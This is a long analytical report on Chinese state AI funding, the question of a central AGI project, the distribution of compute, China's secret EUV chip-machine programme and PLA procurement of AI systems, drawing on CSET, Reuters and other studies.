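The megaproject was only one source of research money. Colvin and colleagues added grants from the natural science foundation and other national programmes, and found $138 million of Chinese spending in 2018 that they could reasonably compare with US federal spending on AI research. They call this a lower bound because it leaves out projects that are mainly in neighbouring fields, such as robotics, but may include some AI research. They did not attempt a national total because most of China's public research budget is too opaque to examine. CSET's broader, less certain estimate was a few billion dollars, though it was more confident that the figure was not in the tens of billions.

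### Where the $184 billion went

A much larger sum went through guidance funds, which the state sets up to steer public and private money into chosen industries. These funds buy shares in companies instead of giving research grants. A city might put 300 million yuan into a fund and a state-owned bank might add 200 million. The fund buys a stake in a second fund, which buys 5% of a robotics company that city officials may never have heard of.

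Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, the economists behind the $184 billion estimate, followed these chains through as many as four layers. They combined two commercial databases of investments with the registration records of Chinese companies. Between 2000 and 2023, they found, government funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI companies in more than 20,000 deals. Only about a fifth of those deals were direct investments. The average comes to

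$184 billion ÷ 9,623 ≈ $19 million per company

Beraja and colleagues defined AI companies broadly. They searched companies' official business descriptions for terms such as "machine learning" and "facial recognition", but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation", and about 1.4 million companies matched. A company that installs automatic packing machines could count even if it had never trained a model.

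Colvin and colleagues point out that guidance funds are not research budgets, because a company can spend money from selling shares on anything, including offices and advertising. They estimate that the funds invested at most $6 billion in AI in 2018. If nearly all of the $184 billion was invested after 2014, when these investments began to grow steadily, the average was about $20 billion a year. The broader definition of AI and the indirect deals that Beraja and colleagues traced may explain much of the gap between the two figures.

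Announcements can exaggerate the sums further. Colvin and colleagues describe how people compared a $15 billion AI fund announced by the city of Tianjin with a year of US federal research spending. The $15 billion was a local government's multi-year target, and the money did not seem to have been spent. The $184 billion is better evidence because it comes from recorded investments, but it is only about a quarter of the capital investment that analysts projected for five American technology companies in 2026 alone.

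Private investors concentrate on rich coastal regions, but government funds are also common in poorer provinces, partly because many of these funds must invest locally. DiPippo and colleagues list these geographic restrictions among the funds' main weaknesses, along with corruption and a preference for quick results. A provincial government that wants local jobs has little reason to fund the best laboratory in Beijing.

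By the end of 2023, the companies that received state money had increased their output of software products by about 500%. Their output grew faster than that of companies with private investors, but it started lower and was still smaller in total. Product counts also don't show whether any of the software was close to the frontier.

State funds may also have attracted private money. Of the 4,115 AI companies with both government and private investors, about 71% received government money first. Beraja and colleagues think direct government investments help private investors find promising companies that suit the policy environment, and consider local favouritism unlikely to be the main reason. The state's role has probably grown since foreign investors began to leave. Deals involving foreigners fell from 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture deals in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023, according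 to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*.

A newer national AI fund is more centralised, with one manager and one source of money. China's national chip fund put 60 billion yuan into it in 2025 (zhangxinyue, 2025), about 25 times the megaproject's four budgets combined. But the AI fund buys shares in separate companies, and it plans to concentrate on robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

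### Does China have a central AGI project?

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) gives the fullest argument that AGI has become a state goal, based mainly on official texts. The 2017 plan mentioned mathematical models and theory for general AI. In 2018 President Xi Jinping urged scientists to explore the field's uncharted frontiers, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Party's top leaders, that China should seize the advantage in AI. Several cities and provinces issued policies on general AI between those speeches. The Jamestown Foundation reads these steps as one policy under the whole-nation system, in which the state builds computing centres and sets standards while companies turn breakthroughs into products.

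Much depends on how one translates *tongyong rengong zhineng*. It can mean AGI or general-purpose AI, which is any system that does many different tasks. The Politburo used the term in 2023, and a few months later an article in the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, explained it in the second, more modest sense. Some of the Jamestown Foundation's examples also fit that sense better. In June 2025 the industry ministry discussed "general" large models as opposed to models for particular industries, and the competitions held in Inner Mongolia and Anhui were for applications. The foundation acknowledges that Xi's 2018 speech did not use the term.

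Semafor's *China's annual summer retreat signals its AI ambitions* (2026) reports that Xi said in February 2026 that China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. It also reports that the leadership invited dozens of scientists and technology experts to its summer retreat that August. Speeches and invitations can show that leaders consider AI important, but officials still have to decide which undertaking gets the resources. Zilan Qian's warning about mistaking ambitions for achievements applies here.

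The evidence from state institutes is stronger, because some of their scientists say plainly that they want human-level AI. CSET found that BIGAI had recruited about 30 leading scientists trained at American and British universities. Its founder, Zhu Songchun, formerly of the University of California, Los Angeles, avoided very large language models, and BIGAI instead works on "small data, big task" systems. An agent of this kind would learn by exploring a real or simulated place, guided by values its designers have given it, rather than from the trillions of words used to train a typical language model.

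*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two state-funded groups working on AGI in the same development zone in Wuhan. The first, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works with Huawei on Zidong Taichu, a large model for text, images and other data. Local companies use the model, and the researchers hope it will improve through use on real problems. The second, from Peking University and led partly by Zhu, is building a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of artificial people that officials could use to predict how a crowd or a city would respond to a policy. Zhu announced version 1.0 in October 2024.

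This is good evidence that the Chinese state pays for AGI research. It is also evidence of a distributed effort, because the two groups use different methods and belong to different institutions. Nelson's argument for parallel research supports trying both methods. But the accounts of what the systems can do come mainly from their developers, and the scale is modest. The Wuhan centre that hosts Zidong Taichu had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it matches the capacity of about 400 H100s.

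Zhu told senior state bodies that his AGI work was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programmes that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist who sits on a national advisory body, made the same comparison in 2024. He complained that competition to build hundreds of models had scattered the country's compute, and he wanted the state to form teams and coordinate resources. Neither appeal shows that the government agreed, and Zhang's suggests that no central project existed at the time, or at least none that he knew of.

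In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between an imaginary believer and an imaginary sceptic, examining budgets and computing clusters as well as speeches. The sceptic won on government policy. Besides the divided megaproject, the sceptic cited an industry ministry programme that listed general AI next to the metaverse and humanoid robots, and planned data centres with just 1,024 chips. In January 2025 the Bank of China had promised 1 trillion yuan over five years, but for the entire AI industry, including robotics and new materials. The sceptic also thought state banks would avoid risky research.

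That evidence is nearly two years old. Since then, China has adopted AI+ and a new Five-Year Plan, and Chinese companies have built much larger clusters. Budgets are also only indirect evidence of intentions, because a government might believe in AGI but leave private companies to build it, as the United States has mostly done.

Later work describes private companies that still compete fiercely. Lin reports that ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro by 75%. Companies also poach one another's researchers, sometimes for millions. The director of a merged project would have little reason to allow such price cuts or poaching.

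*China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls the arrangement "managed pluralism". The government supplies energy, computing centres, chips and training, and companies compete using these resources. This description fits the evidence better than either a single project or a free market. The state has real power over the companies. It can own small stakes that carry special rights and place Party organisations inside firms, and chatbots need a state licence before the public can use them. Baidu had to wait months to release its ERNIE chatbot in 2023. The government could probably force companies into a joint project faster than an American president could.

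There is therefore a fairly strong case that China's leaders want advanced general AI, but only a weak one that a single authority already directs its development. A secret project could exist alongside the public research, though a large one would still need chips. Colvin and colleagues note that three of the 16 megaprojects under a 2006 plan were military and that there is no public information about them. Papers and grant notices would reveal little about such a project, although the army's contracts might reveal more.

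### Who has the chips

Epoch AI figures in United Daily News's *屋漏偏逢連夜雨* (2026) show that Chinese companies owned computing power equal to about 2.6 million H100s in June 2026, compared with about 20 million for American companies. China's official total was 2,592 exaflops at the end of September, according to Global Times. That also equals about 2.6 million H100s at 10^15 FLOP per second each, if officials counted in 16-bit arithmetic. The dates and coverage differ, so the close match is partly luck, but the two figures indicate the same general scale.

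The largest known training clusters use a small part of that total. The table assumes that each Chinese chip has 80% of an H100's speed, which is roughly right for Huawei's Ascend 910C, and that each cluster runs for 90 days at 40% utilisation. It uses Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger and Colossus 2.

| Cluster | Who owns or uses it | Chips | H100-equivalents | Possible training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
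| China Telecom's Ascend cluster | State-owned telephone company | 8,192 | 6,600 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Meituan's training cluster | Private delivery company | 50,000 | 40,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Horinger | Huawei | Various | 81,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Colossus 2, United States | SpaceX | Various | 1.2 million | 3.7 × 10^27 |

China Telecom used its cluster to train Xing4.1-Preview, which it released in early December 2026. The model has 285 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. If China Telecom trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the work would have taken about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or nine days on the whole cluster. The run's scale is less impressive than its proof that Chinese hardware and software can train a model from start to finish.

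In June, Meituan, best known for delivering meals, finished training its LongCat-2.0 model on a cluster about six times larger than the one a state-owned company used for its leading model. Global Times doesn't name the maker of the chips or the owner of the cluster, so Meituan may have rented it. Even so, Meituan's access to such a large cluster suggests that the state is not gathering the country's best chips for a project of its own.

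Meituan's cluster has about 1.5% of China's computing power, and Horinger about 3%. If one authority could combine all of China's 2.6 million H100-equivalents for 90 days, they could perform about 8 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly eight times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. That is an upper limit, because the chips are of many kinds, sit in different places and are needed for other work. Still, China has enough chips for a much larger training run than any of its known clusters could handle.

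Since 2021 the government has been building a national computing network, partly to move work to western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap. One part, Peng Cheng Laboratory's China Computing Net, links computing centres that use different chips. Gao Wen, the laboratory's director, hopes that people will eventually buy computing power as they buy electricity, without caring where it comes from.

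Such a network can send a hospital's computing job to an idle data centre a thousand kilometres away. It is much less useful for training one very large model, which needs fast links between chips. The network could therefore make better use of China's chips without creating a frontier training cluster.

The moves towards integration that Global Times described in December 2026 mostly concern software. BAAI's FlagOS lets developers run the same model on 35 kinds of chip from 21 makers, and its engineers can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day. Huawei has added its chips to a popular open-source program for running models, and DeepSeek has released its own software for them. Such tools would make it easier to pool chips from several makers in one project, but they do not merge laboratories or give one company access to another's chips.

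Financial pressure could do more to bring laboratories together. The research firm Rhodium Group expects China's largest technology companies to double their capital spending to $139 billion in 2026, while their AI laboratories earn less than 8% of that. An index of Chinese technology shares fell 43% between late July and November. If companies lose private funding, they may have to merge or ask the state for money, and officials could then demand that they share chips.

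For now, leading companies still have to find their own computing power. When MiniMax released its M4 model in late 2026, its founder, Yan Junjie, gave it only 50 points out of 100 and said the main constraint was a shortage of computing power. In response, his engineers redesigned the system to use less of it.

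## China's programme to build advanced chip-making machines

Chinese AI companies are short of computing power largely because Chinese factories cannot make enough advanced chips. The factories lack a key machine that only one company in the world sells, and export controls have kept it out of China. The Chinese government is secretly trying to build its own version, and people who know the project call it China's Manhattan Project.

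### What the machine does

A chip factory builds up billions of tiny switches on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine uses light to copy a pattern from a plate called a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The width of the finest line it can print is roughly

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The value of k depends on the factory's methods and is about 0.3 in practice.

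The older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 248 or 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), whereas extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, as TrendForce (2025) explains. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Most EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33. The finest lines are therefore about

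0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nm for immersion DUV

0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nm for EUV

EUV light is hard to work with because nearly every material absorbs it. The machine therefore needs mirrors instead of lenses. Even an excellent mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors, and the source must be extremely bright. Lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn it into a plasma at 200,000°C, which gives off the light.

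ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company to have mastered all this. It built a working prototype in 2001, but chipmakers did not sell chips made with the technology until 2019. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). The German company Zeiss makes the optics in a subsidiary that works exclusively with ASML, which owns part of it. ASML bought its light source supplier, Cymer, in 2013. Intel, Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, invested in ASML to keep the work going. A newcomer would have to reproduce the suppliers' work as well as ASML's.

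A factory without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times with DUV light. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, does this for its "7 nm" chips (the name of a generation, not the size of any part). But the exposures must line up exactly, and errors ruin chips. TrendForce cites estimates that SMIC's next generation, 5 nm, could cost up to 50% more per wafer than TSMC's, with as few as 33% of the chips working. If 80% of TSMC's chips worked, each working SMIC chip would cost

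1.5 × 80 ÷ 33 ≈ 3.6 times as much

TSMC has reached the 2 nm process. China's lack of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines limits both how many AI chips it can make and how good they are.

### The Shenzhen laboratory

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. It filled nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. After failing to match that size, the team made the prototype much larger to get more power. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

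Former ASML engineers built the machine by reverse-engineering ASML's design. Many were born in China and had recently retired, so they had valuable knowledge and fewer professional constraints. In 2019, China began a drive to recruit chip experts from abroad, offering signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000). One veteran engineer received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. At work, he recognised former colleagues who were also using false names, and managers told him to call them by those names.

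About 100 recent graduates take apart components of EUV and DUV machines and put them back together. A camera films each desk, and anyone who successfully reassembles a component gets a bonus. The project also buys parts from old ASML machines, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the real buyer. The optics are the main weakness, because the team has struggled to get mirrors as good as Zeiss's. A state institute in Changchun found a way to feed the EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but it still needs a lot of work.

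A complete ASML machine would make copying much easier. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared one had reached China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there, or any part specially designed for one, according to Shah, Dey and Peverieri in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*. This denial does not rule out a resale by someone else.

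The government runs the project as part of a chip strategy under Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang. Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes around the country, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress. The company keeps its own teams apart so that none knows what the others are doing. Staff on chip teams often sleep at work during the week.

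The chip-machine programme is far more centralised than China's research on AI models. The state sets one goal, controls secrecy and has a coordinator that can combine different organisations' work. But Reuters did not identify anyone with the authority that Groves had over the atomic bomb project, and Ding is responsible for all of Chinese science, not just this programme.

Nobody outside the programme knows its budget either. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* mentions an announcement of $43 billion for EUV lithography. That figure may cover much more than EUV lithography, since Low and colleagues describe a $48 billion national chip fund with lithography as only one of its targets. Even if all $48 billion went to lithography over five years, it would be about 0.05% of China's GDP a year, an eighth of the Manhattan Project's peak share of US GDP. Spending by Huawei and local governments would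 add to that.

### Aishengna and the older machines

In July 2026 a second part of the lithography effort became public, this one making DUV rather than EUV machines. Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set up the company in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion.

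Aishengna took in teams from two rivals, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and the newer Yuliangsheng, according to Potkin's single source. SMEE has received state support since 2002. Yuliangsheng belongs to a group of companies linked to Huawei and was testing its own DUV prototype in 2025. Combining the teams lets the state concentrate scarce engineers on a single product, but it loses some of the protection of having two separate attempts.

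The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. It had delivered the first five by the end of July, reportedly with guidance from State Council-level experts, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). ASML makes about 130 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The Chinese machines still need testing in factories, where they must print thousands of wafers reliably.

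Huawei has a central role here too. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company funds suppliers and presses SMIC to use their equipment. It also reports that the leading Chinese machine uses Zeiss lenses of a kind sold only to ASML. A machine assembled in China can therefore still depend on foreign parts that export controls could cut off.

### How much is outside the central programme?

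Several Chinese chip executives do not think the effort is centralised enough. In an article that Pan and Chen reported on for Reuters in March 2026, the heads of three companies and leading researchers asked the government to establish "China's ASML". They wrote that separate institutions had made breakthroughs in light sources, optics and the stage that moves the wafer, but that combining these into a complete machine was still a challenge. They wanted one body to allocate money and staff. The article also called the chip industry "small, scattered and weak", according to heise's *Lithography systems*.

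The executives may not have known everything about the Shenzhen project, and their companies could gain from more state support. But their complaint fits the other evidence, because start-ups are working on parts of the same problem:

- **Langdao Silex**, founded by former members of a Tsinghua University laboratory, showed an EUV light source in autumn 2026. The company says it produces over 15 watts, whereas commercial machines need about 500. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* adds that the 15 watts is probably measured at the plasma, before the optics lose much of the light.
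- **EUVIC Optics** raised about $7 million in November, mainly from a Singaporean fund, as iXBT reports. It uses solid-state lasers instead of the carbon dioxide lasers that are standard in the industry.

Another group, linked to Tsinghua, wants to produce the light with a particle accelerator. These efforts provide alternatives in case the main design fails, as in Nelson's argument for parallel research. They are much smaller than the main programme, and none has a complete machine.

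### How close is it?

As of early December 2026, no report had shown that the Shenzhen prototype had made a chip. In October, ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* repeated that it had not. Lianhe Zaobao reported that Huawei executive Richard Yu publicly confirmed in September that China was developing EUV machines, but gave no timetable.

Generating the light is an early step. In *China's EUV "breakthrough"*, van Gerven (2025) considered even "prototype" a generous word for a factory-sized machine that had made no chips. Low and colleagues compare the machine with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC first used EUV for commercial 5 nm chips in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. If China took as long from 2025, it would reach the same stage between 2037 and 2039. Low and colleagues also make an estimate from the 23 years between the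 start of commercial EUV development in 1997 and those 5 nm chips. Adding 23 years to 2015, when China made EUV a goal, gives 2038, while adding them to 2021, when serious work began, gives 2044.

The forecasts look further apart than they are, because they refer to different achievements:

| Source | Achievement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
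| People close to the project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Low and colleagues | Large-scale commercial production at 5 nm | Late 2030s |
| The bank UBS | Chinese EUV machines | Not within the next decade |

The UBS forecast comes from TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November that China's advanced chip technology was still 10 to 15 years behind, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). Fouquet has a commercial reason to play down a future competitor, but Low and colleagues, who don't sell chip-making machines, reached a similar result from ASML's history.

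China could move faster than ASML did because it can avoid ASML's mistakes, such as trying liquid xenon as the plasma material before turning to tin. AI could also speed up the software and simulations, which Low and colleagues consider one of the largest uncertainties in their forecast. But ASML's suppliers were already among the best in the world when they started on EUV, and most of China's are not.

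### How the secret came out

Reuters learned of the prototype mainly from two people with knowledge of the project, and others confirmed parts of the story. It then checked patents, government recruitment policies, a research institute's job advertisement and online auctions of old ASML equipment. These public sources made the account more believable, though none would have proved that the laboratory existed.

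By then the recruitment drive had been running for about six years, but the prototype had been finished for less than a year. TechPowerUp was already discussing rumours of a Huawei EUV machine by March 2025. In May, *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* (Hutcheson, 2025) examined claims that a Chinese approach was simpler and smaller than ASML's. The machine Reuters described was enormous, so the rumours were either wrong or about something else.

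Aishengna went unnoticed for almost three years, even though its name, owners and capital were in company records. It had no website, and outsiders had little reason to look it up. After a source named it, Reuters found that it shared an address with Yuliangsheng.

The number of people who know a secret makes a large difference. Suppose that 3,000 people understand what a project is for, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of telling a reporter in any year. Over six years, the chance that at least one does so is

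1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^18,000 ≈ 97%

If isolating teams leaves only 300 people who understand the project, the chance of a leak falls to about 30%. Huawei's separation of its teams could therefore have delayed the leak by years. A project to train an AI model might need only a few hundred researchers, so it could stay secret for longer. But we cannot infer the usual delay from one known leak, because programmes that never leaked are missing from the record.

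### Why the state concentrated its effort here

China's government leaves most AI models to competing companies but runs the EUV project itself. Three differences between the tasks might explain this:

| | EUV machine | Matching today's best AI models | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a rival already done it? | Yes, ASML | Yes, American companies | There is no agreed example |
| What is the main obstacle? | Making and combining very precise parts | Getting enough chips | Chips, and perhaps new ideas |
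| Can Chinese users get a substitute? | Only older machines | Yes, including free open-weight models | No |

The earlier crash programmes suggested that a single command is more useful when the target is known. The Shenzhen engineers know that an EUV machine can work and what its parts must do, whereas someone trying to build AGI has no finished example to take apart. But a known target cannot fully explain why the state put the chip-machine work under a single command, because Chinese companies that want to match the best American models also have one, and the state has not merged them.

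The state has a stronger reason to coordinate work on chip-making machines than work on AI models. An EUV machine needs an excellent light source and equally good mirrors to print chips, and no single Chinese company makes both. If several companies each built an incomplete machine, the results would be worth very little. By contrast, an AI company such as DeepSeek can train and release a model with its own staff if it has enough chips, and several companies can do this at once and sell different models.

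The lack of a supplier may matter most, because it makes customers more willing to use domestic machines. Chinese factories long preferred ASML's. SMEE also had state support and a known target, but its 90 nm machine, first built in 2011, has never sold commercially. American Affairs argues that without US export controls, Chinese factories would have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic tools. Once ASML could no longer sell them what they needed, they had a reason to help a Chinese company improve its machines. AI companies, by contrast, already had customers and private investors.

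The timing supports this explanation. Under American pressure, the Netherlands blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, and China's recruitment drive began the same year. But Huawei also lost access to TSMC's factories in 2020, which gave it its own reason to organise the work. All these conditions occurred together in a single case, so their effects cannot be separated. The programme also has not yet produced a working chip, so it is not evidence that concentration succeeds where competition would have failed. And the state does not always need a missing supplier to concentrate its effort. China made the C919 airliner a national megaproject although its airlines could buy from Airbus and Boeing.

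## What the Chinese army's contracts show

The Shenzhen laboratory became known through leaks, but the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes China's navy, air force and missile forces, publishes many of its purchases. It posts tenders, or requests for bids, on a procurement website, along with award notices that name the winner and often give the price. These documents form one of the fullest public records of a military's AI purchases. Researchers can also search them for a central military AI project that might not appear in scientific papers.

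### How CSET found the contracts

For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of getting civilian companies and universities to help modernise the armed forces. The researchers work at CSET, the Georgetown centre that produced the earlier study of Chinese papers on general AI.

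The researchers first searched for notices containing Chinese terms such as "neural network", "speech recognition" and "swarm". They then compared the project title in each possible match with longer lists of terms, and had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, judge whether the purchase fitted a written definition of AI. If the two checks gave different results, a person read the notice and decided. The same model extracted the prices, winners and bidders, and the researchers checked a sample of its work by hand.

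The definition was broad. It excluded medical systems but included any purchase that might involve AI software, hardware that could contain or run such software, or the collection and processing of data. The list of terms for titles included general words such as "server", "data" and "simulation". A virtual reality trainer or a rack of computers could therefore count if the language model or a human reader classified it as fitting the definition.

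3,789 organisations bid for these contracts and 1,560 won at least one. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more, counting subsidiaries' contracts as their parent organisations'.

### What the money adds up to

Only 2,090 of the notices gave a price, and those contracts were worth $535.5 million. If the other contracts cost the same on average, the total is about $730 million:

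$535.5 million ÷ 2,090 ≈ $256,000 per contract

$256,000 × 2,857 ≈ $730 million

Estimating the missing prices separately for each kind of contract winner gives a similar total, about $710 million. Either way, the army was spending roughly $360 million a year on the AI-related purchases that outsiders could see, which would be about 0.1% of a $300 billion military budget. The two-year total is less than the $800 million ceiling on the Pentagon's four contracts with AI companies.

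However, the $730 million leaves out some of the army's AI spending. The dataset contains no classified contracts, and a set of notices from January to April 2023 is missing. If those months had as many notices as the average month in the rest of 2023, filling the gap would add as many as 520 contracts, worth about $130 million. Award notices also would not include the salaries of staff at the army's own laboratories.

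The figure isn't a safe lower bound for AI research spending either. If a unit buys a drone with some automatic navigation, the whole price counts, including the airframe and engine. If it buys a server for storing sensor data, the contract may count even though nobody does any research. This broad definition inflates the total, but the total also leaves out secret contracts, and it's impossible to tell from the notices which error is larger.

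An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), examined 66,207 procurement notices that army units and state-owned arms companies published in 2020. About a quarter were confidential or secret, though only about one in eight equipment contracts were. These are shares of notices, not of spending, so a few very expensive secret contracts could account for much of the money. Some secret purchases may also never have produced a notice.

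Growth is easier to measure than the total, because the same method covers both years. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They print the increase as 16%, but it is actually 20%:

1,249 ÷ 1,039 ≈ 1.20

The printed figure may come from dividing the increase by the 2024 count, which gives 16.8%. The total value of the contracts rose by 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. The army awarded more contracts, but the average value per notice fell by about 6%. The trend in value is also fragile, since the remaining months account for 20% of the notices but 35% of the known value, probably because of a few large contracts.

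### Why the 2021 estimate was higher

Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the army probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, over four times the later figure. They had found 343 AI-related contracts among 18,354 public equipment contracts from April to November 2020, or 1.9%. China's official military budget for 2021 was $209 billion, and equipment had taken about 41% of the budget in 2017. Combining these figures gives the same result:

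$209 billion × 0.41 × 0.019 ≈ $1.6 billion

This calculation covers the whole equipment budget, including secret purchases, but it treats a share of contracts as a share of money. A warship costs thousands of times as much as a translation program, so if AI contracts are smaller than average, the calculation overestimates AI spending.

The two studies also covered different buyers. Only 3,726 of the public equipment contracts from 2020 came from the army's service branches, and many of the rest came from state-owned arms companies. In the newer dataset, the army was usually the buyer. The drop from $1.6 billion to about $360 million a year is therefore not evidence that China cut its military AI spending.

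### Who wins the contracts

The 338 repeat winners can be divided by ownership. The number of state-owned companies and their contract total in this table follow from other figures in the study:

| | Organisations | Contracts | Known value | Average known price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
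| Companies that declare no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

Companies that declared no state ownership made up nearly three-quarters of the organisations and won the most contracts. But the 40 state-owned companies received 63% of the money. Research institutes that belong to state-owned companies won contracts worth $132.9 million, about a quarter of the known value of all contracts in the dataset.

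Contracts were fairly concentrated too. Twenty-five organisations, fewer than 2% of the winners, won 23% of the contracts. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, won 90, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92. But 1,222 organisations won one contract each, together about 43% of the total.

McFaul and colleagues relied on companies' own disclosures to identify those without declared state ownership, and they expect that many of these have informal or hidden ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, for example, is a drone maker founded by a former engineer at a state aircraft institute, and two regional governments have invested in it. The most successful company in this category was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts, including one for a speech translation system. It used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, which helped build China's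 surveillance systems.

All three groups won between 61% and 63% of the contracts for which they appeared as bidders. Smaller companies could be competing on equal terms with state-owned ones, but the data leave out many losing bids because a notice names at most three bidders. The companies could also have been competing for different work, since the state-owned ones won much larger contracts. Two-thirds of the smaller companies without declared state ownership were founded after 2010.

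The army's supplier base was already broad before 2023. CSET identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment in the 2020 data, most of them private technology companies founded after 2010.

### What the army asks for

Award notices often have titles as vague as "a certain model algorithm". Tenders give more detail, because companies need to know what the customer wants before they can bid. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024.

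Many of the requests were for systems to help officers make decisions. The army sees such systems partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses among its officers. One unit wanted software to predict how certain kinds of events would develop, based on reports of when and where earlier ones had happened. Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others asked for ways to combine information about a target from several sources.

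The army also wanted to counter particular American strengths. Probasco and colleagues found numerous requests for technology to detect US ships and submarines, and others for ways to counteract US systems in space. Some units asked for tools to produce or recognise deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound. Military bases wanted systems that identify people by their faces or the way they walk.

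Most requests had relatively small budgets, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. That is long enough to adapt existing software, as the US Army's recruiting chatbot showed, but not to develop a new combat aircraft. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues take the short deadlines as a sign that the army is experimenting and building prototypes.

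They did not count the requests by purpose, because some were too vague and others covered several tasks. The examples therefore show the range of the army's interests but not how much it spends on each. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests would not give a reliable success rate, because the army may repeat or cancel a request, or announce no winner.

### DeepSeek and Qwen in the tenders

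Since at least October 2024, army units have also asked for AI models by name. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a Jamestown Foundation study, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. A Reuters investigation, published in the Taipei Times the same month as the study, found a dozen tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen, so the dozen is the more reliable figure.

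Dozens of documents are a tiny part of the army's purchasing. Cheung and Lau write that the website posts around 25,000 notices a day, but Fedasiuk and colleagues' 66,207 notices from eight months of 2020 average only about 270 a day. The two figures probably count different things, so the exact share is uncertain.

Other documents name more models. This selection comes from McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, and from IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which describes the procurement records in the two House committees' November report:

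| Date | What the army wanted | Models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for an office network, with the option of adapting it | Zhipu's GLM |
| March 2025 | A training range for cyberattack and defence | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | Chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek and Qwen |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, and analysis of flight paths and images | DeepSeek |
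| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek and Qwen |
| May 2026 | Tools to write software and build AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |

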